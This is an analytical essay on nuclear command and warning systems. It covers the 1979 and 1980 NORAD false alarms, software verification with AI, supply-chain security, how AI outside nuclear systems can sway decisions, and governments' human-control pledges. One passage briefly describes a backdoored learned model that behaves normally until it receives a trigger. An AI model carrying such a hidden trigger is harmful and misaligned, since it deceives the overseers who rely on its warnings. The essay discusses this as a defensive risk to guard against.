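Computers at radar sites and satellite ground stations reduce raw measurements to short reports. NORAD's computers combine the reports, display them and send the results to other command posts. Computers in the launch centers receive orders and monitor the missiles.

The most detailed public account of the middle step is still *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It describes a system called 427M, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. The system had three parts, which handled messages, processed missile warnings and tracked satellites. GAO considered the message-handling part the most critical because it controlled all communications. One of that part's two computers processed live data while the other ran as a backup.

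According to Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the warning satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to the four main command posts. Officers there could compare NORAD's reports with the sensor data.

### Retiring the floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) can carry a president's launch order to the missile crews. It has been fully operational since January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. Until June 2019 it stored data on 8-inch floppy disks. The Air Force then switched to what a squadron commander called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", as Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (2019).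 GAO had expected new storage by 2017, according to Doffman (2019), so the change was about two years late.

News reports exaggerated both the age of the disks and the size of the change. Task & Purpose wrote that the Pentagon had used them for more than 50 years, but IBM did not introduce 8-inch disks until 1971. The New York Times wrote that the department had moved away from the system itself, but the same article, excerpted by beSpacific, quotes an Air Force spokesman saying that SACCS was "still in use today". The Air Force had replaced the storage, but it kept the isolated IBM Series/1 computers from the 1970s, according to an Ars Technica report on Slashdot.

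The squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, defended that isolation. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he told a reporter, and The Washington Times (2019) repeated the remark. An IP address identifies a device on an internet-style network, and a machine without one is safe from attacks that need such a network. But it is still exposed to insiders, infected maintenance equipment and tampered spare parts. The risk from parts also applied to the new storage units, which came from a supplier.

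Digital replacements could be faster and easier to repair, but Hays warns that they need cyber defenses and supply-chain security that the analog equipment did not. A bug in shared software can also appear at every site on the same day, whereas old equipment built separately for each job tends to fail in one place.

However, age and isolation do not explain the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. NORAD had just brought its 427M computer system into use, and it was already poorly suited to its job because the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers not designed to process data as it arrived. GAO found that programmers had to write extra software to compensate.

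### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was testing the 427M computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

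Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, Brzezinski was one minute from calling President Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum attached to William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the direct sensor data contradicted NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the screen. Brown wrote that a conference of officers dismissed the threat in less than six minutes, but according to a later posting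 by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown had reason to stress how well the system had recovered.

Brown prohibited connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD also built a separate test site in Colorado Springs for $16 million, so programmers would no longer test software on the live system.

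Lin argues that an AI assigned to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would. That depends on where the AI gets its data. A program reading only NORAD's processed output would have been fooled, but one that also read the direct feeds would have received the same contradictory data as the officers, and even a simple rule could have flagged the contradiction. Any automatic check on a computer therefore needs data that has not passed through that computer.

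### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although NORAD reported no launches. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

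The cause was the way NORAD tested its lines. It constantly sent the command posts a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators blamed a faulty chip in the multiplexer, the device that assembled outgoing messages. The chip, which GAO (1985) told Congress cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that "000" could become "002" or "200".

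Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers rejected the warning within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. The last two clues were partly luck. If the chip had sent the same plausible numbers to everyone, only the sensor data would have exposed the error.

NORAD found the fault by running the system in the same configuration on June 6, but the system sent out the false warning again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. The separate test site might have prevented this, but it did not begin operating until September 29.

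NORAD then made several changes:

- It gave the filler message a new format with no missile numbers.
- It installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which its own staff had previously been unable to see.
- It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- SAC told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

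Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message has changed on the way. The sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches the multiplexer. If the multiplexer corrupted the message first, the number would match the corrupted version and the receiver would not detect the error.

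Computing faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences that senior officers held between January 1979 and June 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, but GAO said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments are defensible, because starting bomber engines falls far short of launching missiles. However, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

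### Where a model would run

Engineers who want to add a learned model must first decide where to run it. A data center can supply plenty of memory and power, but a site that depends on a remote data center loses the model when its link fails, and links are most likely to fail during a nuclear attack. A model on the site's own computers would keep working if they had enough memory and power to run it.

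A model needs at least enough memory to store its parameters, the values it learned in training. A model with a billion one-byte parameters needs about a gigabyte and runs on a laptop. One with 100 billion two-byte parameters needs about 200 gigabytes, which usually means several specialized chips. A server with eight of these chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running it for two weeks on backup power would take about 3,400 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. A large command post could probably supply that much, but a launch center running on batteries could not run the server for long.

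A site could use a large remote model in normal times and a small local one when cut off. The crew would then lose the better tool just as the situation became most dangerous. The switch could also mislead officers. If the small model flags twice as many objects as threats, the threat count on the display will double when the link fails, and they might mistake the increase for enemy action. The display should therefore show which model is running, and crews should regularly practice with the small one.

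### Updating an isolated site

A model also needs updates, for example when an opponent fields a new missile. The slowest links cannot carry them.

**Worked example: sending files at 50 bits per second**

| What headquarters sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 150-character message | 1,200 bits | 24 seconds |
| A 256-bit fingerprint of a file | 256 bits | About 5 seconds |
| A revised rule of one kilobyte | 8,000 bits | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
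| A partial model update of 10 megabytes | 80 million bits | About 19 days |
| A full model update of one gigabyte | 8 billion bits | About 5 years |

A revised rule could go over the link in an emergency, but a new model needs a faster cable or a courier. A one-gigabyte model would fill roughly a thousand of the old floppy disks, so they would have been little help.

The slow link is still useful for checking the file the courier brings. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number calculated from a whole file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different number. Headquarters could send the fingerprint by radio and the file by courier, so an attacker would have to tamper with both. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one headquarters approved, but not that the model in it works well.

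Couriers cannot deliver a new model to every site at once, so sites might use different versions for weeks. Two sites could then give different warnings from the same data. Every report should include the model's version number, and each site should keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

Authority to update the software is partly a command function, because anyone who can change a warning model's threshold can change how often the president receives attack warnings, even without access to the sensors or launch codes. The supplier should therefore not be able to install updates by itself. An independent team could test each update, a designated commander could approve it, and two people at the site could install it.

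### Testing and proof

Engineers use formal verification to prove what a conventional program will do. They write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted input.

| Method | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing conventional code | The program worked on the chosen inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
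| Formal verification | The program meets its specification on every permitted input | A wrong specification or faulty hardware |
| Testing a learned model on a sample | An estimated error rate on similar inputs | Unfamiliar or deceptive inputs |
| Checking each output during use | This output follows the rule | Errors that the rule does not cover |

The 1980 false alarm shows why one method is not enough. A natural specification for NORAD's message software would require the missile count in outgoing messages to match the count it received. A proof could establish that the code never changes the count, but it would assume that the chips work, so it would not have prevented this alarm, which was caused by a failed chip. The check on outgoing messages that NORAD added afterwards could have caught the error.

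The 1979 alarm occurred because two programs were not kept apart, and engineers can now prove that a system keeps programs separate. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, reported in August that it had completed the security proofs for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and it controls what each program can access. The proofs show that it stops one program from altering or learning another's data without authorization. A test program on such a kernel could not write to the live display unless someone had configured the system to allow it.

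Engineers cannot do the same for a model that recognizes missiles, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of which infrared spots are missiles. They can prove limited properties of small networks, for instance that a slight change in one particular input will not change the answer.

Such models are also harder to repair after a failure, because nobody can read their learned numbers as rules. Investigators traced the 1980 false alarm to one chip on a circuit board, whereas with a learned model they might know only that its output had been wrong.

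### Using AI to prove software correct

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Engineers had already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash. Claude turned the fuzzing tests into mathematical statements and proved them for all inputs up to a set size. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that this work produced about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

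Nobody has to read those 180 million lines or trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker checks each step and rejects an invalid proof, so an AI that makes something up has to try again. The finished software contains no AI, so this use of AI is much easier to accept in nuclear systems than a model that runs during an attack.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They show that the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but not that their answers are right, so a program that printed "200 missiles" for every input could pass.

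Google DeepMind went further in November with *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI-written proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. Among other things, the proofs establish authentication, which missile crews also need for launch orders. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are still a lot to review carefully, though they are only about 1/250 the length of the proofs.

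Progress has been fast. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models (2025)* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined with a verification tool on nine control systems from Lockheed Martin, a major weapons maker, and reported 46.5 percent accuracy. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but nobody was using AI to prove properties of Signal's compiled code at that time.

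Deciding what to prove is now harder than proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a proof covers only its specification and its model of the program. For a nuclear system, officers who understand the job would have to help write the specification, because a programmer may not know that a test message must never look like an attack. The software underneath a verified program may also be faulty. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fuzzed a verified data-compression program and found a memory error in the unverified software that ran it.

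### Isolation and repair

AI tools that help defenders find bugs also help attackers. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. According to OpenNET, one of the flaws Claude found was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its reserved memory, which sometimes allows an attacker to take control.

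Such libraries are a supply-chain problem because they are built into other companies' products. A base might buy a program for displaying maintenance reports without knowing that it contains libexpat, and so ignore the warning about the flaw. Operators need a list of every component in every program, including components nested inside other components.

For a learned model, the list would include its training data and any earlier model its makers built on. Someone who tampered with either could make the model behave normally until it received a particular signal. Reviewers can search source code for such a trigger, but they cannot reliably find one in billions of learned numbers.

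Isolation keeps many attackers out but delays security patches. Suppose a networked computer gets a patch three days after a flaw becomes known, while technicians visit an isolated one every 90 days. If flaws come to light at random times, the isolated computer waits 45 days on average, or 15 times as long. It is still safer if isolation makes an attacker more than 15 times less likely to reach it on any given day. A computer with no outside connections probably meets that condition, but one that technicians regularly plug their laptops into may not. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, could spread on USB drives and had damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant.

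AI makes the delay in patching riskier. If it raises the number of flaws discovered in the isolated computer's software from four a year to 40, the average number waiting for a patch rises from about 0.5 to about 5. More frequent visits would shorten the wait, but each visit is another chance to bring in infected equipment or install a bad patch.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* proposes proving software secure instead of rushing to fix each new flaw. Galois is a formal-methods company, so it stands to benefit from this approach, but the argument is strongest for isolated nuclear sites because patches reach them so slowly. A program that cannot misuse memory needs fewer patches. Proofs about compiled code, like those for Signal, also help with supply-chain security because they apply to the instructions that the processor runs. A compromised compiler (the tool that translates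 source code into those instructions) could not secretly break a proved property.

When a patch is unavoidable, engineers can use AI to update the proof and check it before the courier leaves. A learned model cannot be repaired this way, because retraining it to fix one error can change its answers on unrelated inputs. Testers would have to repeat the whole evaluation before anyone carried the new version to a site.

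## How AI outside the nuclear system affects nuclear decisions

Engineers could prove every program in a launch center correct, and a president could still make a terrible decision because of a bad intelligence report. In a crisis, photographs, intercepted calls and news stories reach the White House through systems that nobody classes as nuclear. A critic could turn this into an objection to sorting AI by nuclear function:

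1. In a crisis the functions run together, because the same few people monitor, plan, advise and decide at once.
2. Much of what those people know comes from systems outside NC3.
3. AI in the outside systems can therefore change a nuclear decision without any fault in a nuclear system.
4. Rules that assign AI to nuclear functions do not cover the outside systems.
5. Separating the functions therefore gives little protection.

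People combine functions in a crisis. STRATCOM's commander, for example, briefs the president on both the threat and the options. The tasks are still judged by different criteria, and fear does not affect whether a launch code matches, for instance. The danger is that someone performing several tasks can carry a mistaken belief from one to the next.

Leaders depend more on outside systems when they have more time. During a half-hour missile attack, warning satellites and radars supply most of the evidence. In other crises, as Shanahan points out, leaders may have days or weeks, and they would then rely far more on reports about what the enemy is moving and saying.

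False information from outside the nuclear system can provoke a nuclear threat, though a threat is still far from a launch. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) describes a website's false report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry then said the story was fictitious.

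### Shared satellites, aircraft and networks

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, links, platforms or command posts between nuclear and conventional missions. The AEHF satellites that would carry a launch order also serve conventional forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. The infrared satellites that watch for a Russian nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles. B-52 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Saltini and colleagues quote a 2015 GAO finding that most NC3 systems support both missions.

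James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, makes the best-known case that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces is dangerous. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expects each side in a conventional war with China or Russia to have reason to attack the other's communications and sensors. Because many of these serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an attack meant to win a conventional battle would also weaken nuclear command, and the victim might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* likewise identifies shared command and control as a bigger danger than weapons that can carry either kind of warhead.

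In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a RAND study for Air Force Global Strike Command, Snyder and Blanc (2023) call these worries overstated. They found that the United States never fully separated nuclear and conventional systems during the Cold War. It had a few purely nuclear links, such as rockets that would broadcast launch orders, but short-range nuclear weapons were so common that ordinary military networks also had to carry nuclear orders. Some sharing is unavoidable because a radar generally cannot tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear. Separation would also be hard to prove to an opponent, because nothing physically stops a country from using a satellite designated for nuclear missions in a conventional war.

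Sharing has a long history, but that does not show it is still as safe as it was. Snyder and Blanc accept that conventional weapons can now threaten warning satellites and command networks in ways they could not during the Cold War. They also identify a problem with backups. A president who has five links is under less pressure to escalate after losing one, but an enemy may also feel freer to attack one of five links than the only one.

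The limited evidence from real wars is mildly reassuring. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that countries have attacked systems that have both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. It adds that uncertainty about which systems are nuclear may deter an attacker. But a few wars without nuclear escalation cannot rule out a rare disaster.

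AI could make entanglement more dangerous by recommending attacks on systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang warn that poorly trained planning software could give too little weight to escalation and lead to unintended strikes on an enemy's nuclear command. Suppose such software ranks an enemy radio station as a top target because nine-tenths of its traffic directs artillery. If the other tenth connects missile bases to the capital, destroying the station could look like the first step of a nuclear attack. A fixed list of forbidden targets would prevent this only if someone already knew that the station also served the missile bases.

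### What the Pentagon plans to connect

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is a Pentagon effort, begun in 2019, to share data among sensors and commanders in all the services and with allies. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) stresses that CJADC2 is a way of using data to make and communicate decisions, not a system. Because there is no single system for NC3 to join, the services would have to connect particular networks one by one.

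The Department of Defense's public *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) has only one sentence on nuclear command and communications, in which the department promises to "collaborate and integrate" with them "where appropriate". The document discusses AI elsewhere, mainly as a way to speed up commanders' decisions. The classified version probably contains more detail, since Janes (2021) reported that it would include specifics on nuclear command systems.

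*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) presents the plan as an example of AI entering nuclear command. This is a reasonable inference from separate statements about AI and about nuclear integration, because a shared network could carry data that AI has processed. However, the public document does not announce any AI tool for nuclear command. Klare and Liang's warning about unintended strikes is also an inference.

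The military's stated reason for sharing is more modest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force wanted NC3 to benefit from CJADC2 so that messages can take another route if one fails. That requires shared links, but nuclear commanders could use them without accepting the conclusions AI draws from conventional intelligence. Hays supports aligning the two efforts and insists that nuclear safety and control must remain a non-negotiable priority.

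Conventional and nuclear forces also need different rules for when communications fail. The Department of Defense wants conventional commanders who lose contact to act on their superior's intent. It also expects AI to create a need for "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities, meaning permissions that take effect when a specified event occurs. Such permissions could save time for a supply convoy, but a similar rule for American nuclear forces could make a lost connection sufficient authority for a launch, which negative control is supposed to prevent. Engineers who connect the two forces' networks therefore need to share data without extending these permissions to nuclear forces.

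### Shanahan's four pathways

Even with no further connections, AI could affect nuclear decisions in four ways that Shanahan describes.

Cascading errors occur when one model's mistake becomes another model's input. A small error in a sensor's software could change a threat estimate, which could then change the list of recommended targets. Several models working together could also produce results that nobody designed or expected. Shanahan worries that automation bias would make people less likely to stop a chain of errors.

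AI outside the nuclear system, such as in conventional intelligence sensors, can influence leaders who don't know it is there. Shanahan mentions the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon program he once led. An officer may be properly skeptical of a nuclear planning tool but trust a photograph's caption without knowing that a model wrote it.

Language models can affect nuclear decisions through ordinary office work. An analyst might use one to summarize reports on an enemy's economy, and a nuclear planner might later rely on the summary. Shanahan considered the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models are much better, but greater reliability could make hidden influence worse, because readers would have less reason to check the models' work.

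AI agents add the risk that software's own actions will change its measurements. Suppose an agent maintains a map of enemy missile launchers. It finds one near a forest and orders twice as many satellite photographs of the area. It then finds twice as many launchers and reports a buildup, although the enemy has moved nothing. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but an agent could order the photographs and update the map before anyone noticed.

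Shanahan supports these warnings by reasoning about how the technology behaves, not by citing documented nuclear incidents. Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. That is weak evidence about command and control, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning or command systems.

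### A hypothetical error, step by step

In a hypothetical case, the United States is in a tense standoff with a nuclear-armed rival, and a satellite photographs a camouflage-netted long truck that is actually a mobile crane.

| Step | What happens | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An image model labels the truck a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 62 percent | Infrastructure |
| 2 | A busy analyst forwards the label and the score without opening the photograph | First crossing into human judgment: a person has accepted the label |
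| 3 | A language model summarizes 40 reports and writes that "a missile launcher has left its base", leaving out the score | Infrastructure, doing work that requires judgment |
| 4 | A second agency's software repeats the claim in new words, and an analyst there approves the report | Second crossing: another person has accepted the claim |
| 5 | An adviser tells the president that two agencies have independently confirmed it | Third crossing: the adviser has mistaken repetition for confirmation |
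| 6 | The president orders crews to arm the bombers | Exercise of nuclear authority |

The error in the step 3 summary is the easiest to overlook, because summarizing looks like clerical work. Under the substitution test, the summary is more than infrastructure, because an analyst writing it would have influenced whether the president heard about the doubt, and the software now has that influence.

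The errors compound quickly. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is moving its launchers out of their bases, and the model reports that it is. With the model's doubt included, this report is twice as likely if the launchers are moving out as if they aren't, which should raise the adviser's estimate to 33 percent. If the doubt is left out, the report seems four times as likely, and the estimate rises to 50 percent. If the adviser also counts the report twice, the estimate rises to 80 percent.

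No nuclear system has failed. The warning satellites correctly show no launches, and the president's order is genuine. But the rival may see crews loading the bombers and respond by dispersing its real launchers, which would seem to confirm the false report. American officers would also find a later false alarm more convincing.

The objection's first four premises therefore contain a good deal of truth, but its conclusion is too strong. The misidentified crane led to an alert, but the error could not create a fake launch order or make a radar detect missiles. Separating functions limits how far the error can spread, but the president can still be misinformed. Reviewers therefore also need to trace important claims from their origin to the president, whichever agency owns the computers along the way.

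Klare and Liang propose separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, with a human carrying information between them. This "firebreak" would stop a false warning from automatically becoming an order. It would do little to stop the claim about the crane, because two analysts and an adviser each passed that claim on without the information they needed about where it came from.

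### Recording where each claim came from

In the hypothetical case, the most direct remedy is to give the original photograph an identification number and attach that number to every claim based on it. Software could then warn the adviser that both reports depend on the same photograph. The number would not have to reveal anything secret about the satellite.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* already sets rules for how American intelligence agencies cite sources in finished reports. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the wider standards for analysis came from a law passed after the September 11 attacks. That law requires analysts to use all available sources and proper methods. MeriTalk reports that a newer standard for publicly available information also covers generative AI tools.

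Citations alone may not reveal double counting. The second agency could correctly cite the first agency's report, and the adviser would still have to open that report to find the photograph. Tracking a claim through several summaries would require agencies to use compatible software and analysts to spend time correcting the links. Tracking also fails if a language model attaches the wrong number to a claim, so a rule-based program should copy the numbers.

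### Disclosing the use of AI

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. The government has adopted narrower rules. The framework published with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* in 2024 barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they sufficiently warned readers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, puts a standard label on products made without human involvement and, according to ExecutiveGov, has called itself the first American intelligence agency to do so routinely.

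Neither rule would have helped with the crane, because analysts approved both reports, so neither was purely the work of a machine. Shanahan's broader rule would cover them, but once most reports involve some AI, nearly all would carry the label and readers would learn to ignore it. A more useful label would state what the AI did, for example "AI identified the vehicle; no analyst has checked the photograph".

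The 2024 rule may also no longer apply. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* reports that a June 2026 memorandum from President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum that accompanied the framework. Agencies could still keep their own labels. They may need them more because the president wants national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

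### Keeping some sources separate

An agency could have a small team examine the original evidence without using the shared models or reading their summaries. In the hypothetical case, someone on the team might have recognized that the photograph showed a crane.

If an agency receives 100,000 images a day and each takes five minutes to examine, checking all of them would require about 1,040 analysts working eight-hour days. Checking 1 percent would require about ten. The agency could prioritize images that might affect nuclear alert levels, but it should also check some at random, because the shared model might fail to flag an important one.

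Checking warnings against an independent source worked in 1979 and 1980, when direct sensor data showed that NORAD's warnings were false. This is harder with language models, because two agencies may buy differently named products that run on the same model. Buyers would need to ask suppliers which model each product uses, and check again after every major update.

### Practicing with AI that fails

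Exercises can show whether people notice a bad summary when they are tired and short of time. Saltini and colleagues wrote their primer for scenario exercises on AI in NC3, so outside experts have begun to practice. STRATCOM does not publish its exercise scripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include AI failures.

The organizers should put the failure into an ordinary exercise without announcing it, because participants who expect the AI to fail will check it more carefully than usual. They could give half the teams two reports with a common source and the other half two independent reports, then compare how confident the teams become. If both groups are equally confident, the first group is not noticing that its reports share a source.

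The main drawback is that exercises take up the time of senior officials, who are the hardest people to schedule and most need the practice. A fake report could also end up in real intelligence files, much as test data reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. Organizers would need to mark every exercise report with a label that software cannot remove when it writes a summary. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear system in a real crisis. Snyder and Blanc recommend telling leaders in advance how their command systems would degrade under attack. The same briefing could cover which intelligence reports would become less reliable if a shared model failed.

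## What rules on human control require

Governments have responded to these dangers mainly by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the wording of their promises differs. Some cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others could also cover the warning, advice and communications that lead up to it.

### From the 2022 statement to the Biden–Xi understanding

In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The promise therefore applies to any software, including the rule-based programs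 that have handled missile warnings for decades.

That October, the Biden administration used almost the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

China had made no matching promise. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make one (OODA Loop, *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, 2024). Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) notes that this wording comes from the two governments' accounts of the meeting. It is a political understanding, not a treaty, and it leaves out the words "informing and executing".

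The United States also tried to spread the broader wording through its Political Declaration on military AI, which other countries could join. The 2023 draft included the wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan and Kimball note. Klare and Liang, in a 2024 Arms Control Association paper, still write that the declaration has a nuclear clause, apparently because they relied on the draft.

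### What Congress wrote in Section 1638

In December 2024, Congress included a policy on AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 (reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section begins with Congress's view that AI could help secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve computer models of the weapons, provided people take particular care.

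The section then declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways AI could do so: through the functioning of weapons systems, through the validation of messages from command authorities, and by weakening the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

Congress protected the human actions that follow the president's decision, when officers authenticate the order and carry it out. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision, so the two texts barely overlap, but Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats them as the same policy. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarizes the section as requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase that Congress did not use. *U.S. Sets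 Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, says it keeps "final authorization" under human control, which is closer to what Biden and Xi said than to what Congress wrote.

The focus on execution has one advantage. If a president switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis, the government could argue that a human had made the decision to use nuclear weapons in advance, which would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. The system would be much harder to reconcile with a principle that requires human actions when the order is carried out.

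Unlike a posture review, Section 1638 is a law, so a president cannot simply withdraw it. But Congress wrote "should", set no penalty, gave no official a specific duty and asked for no reports.

### American policy since then

In May 2026, the Trump administration told the NPT review conference that it would always keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. The Arms Control Association calls this a reaffirmation, but the new wording omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The commitment could now be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or narrower, because a single human somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

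In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance". That probably includes the framework that had repeated the human-in-the-loop policy. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be controllable and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which endorses human command in general but does not set a nuclear rule. It also orders a classified annex, which may contain more specific rules.

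In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger restriction. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the final text that negotiators had agreed on, which was not yet law.

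| Commitment | What humans must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Political promise |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same, including decisions to stop | Policy of one administration |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | Law, with no penalty |
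| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy of one administration |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | None unless enacted |

### Three tools, two wordings

The Biden–Xi understanding and the Senate committee's ban would both allow a classifier that determines whether a hot spot is a missile, a language model that summarizes intelligence for the president's briefing, and a router that selects which links carry conferences and launch orders. None of these systems decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

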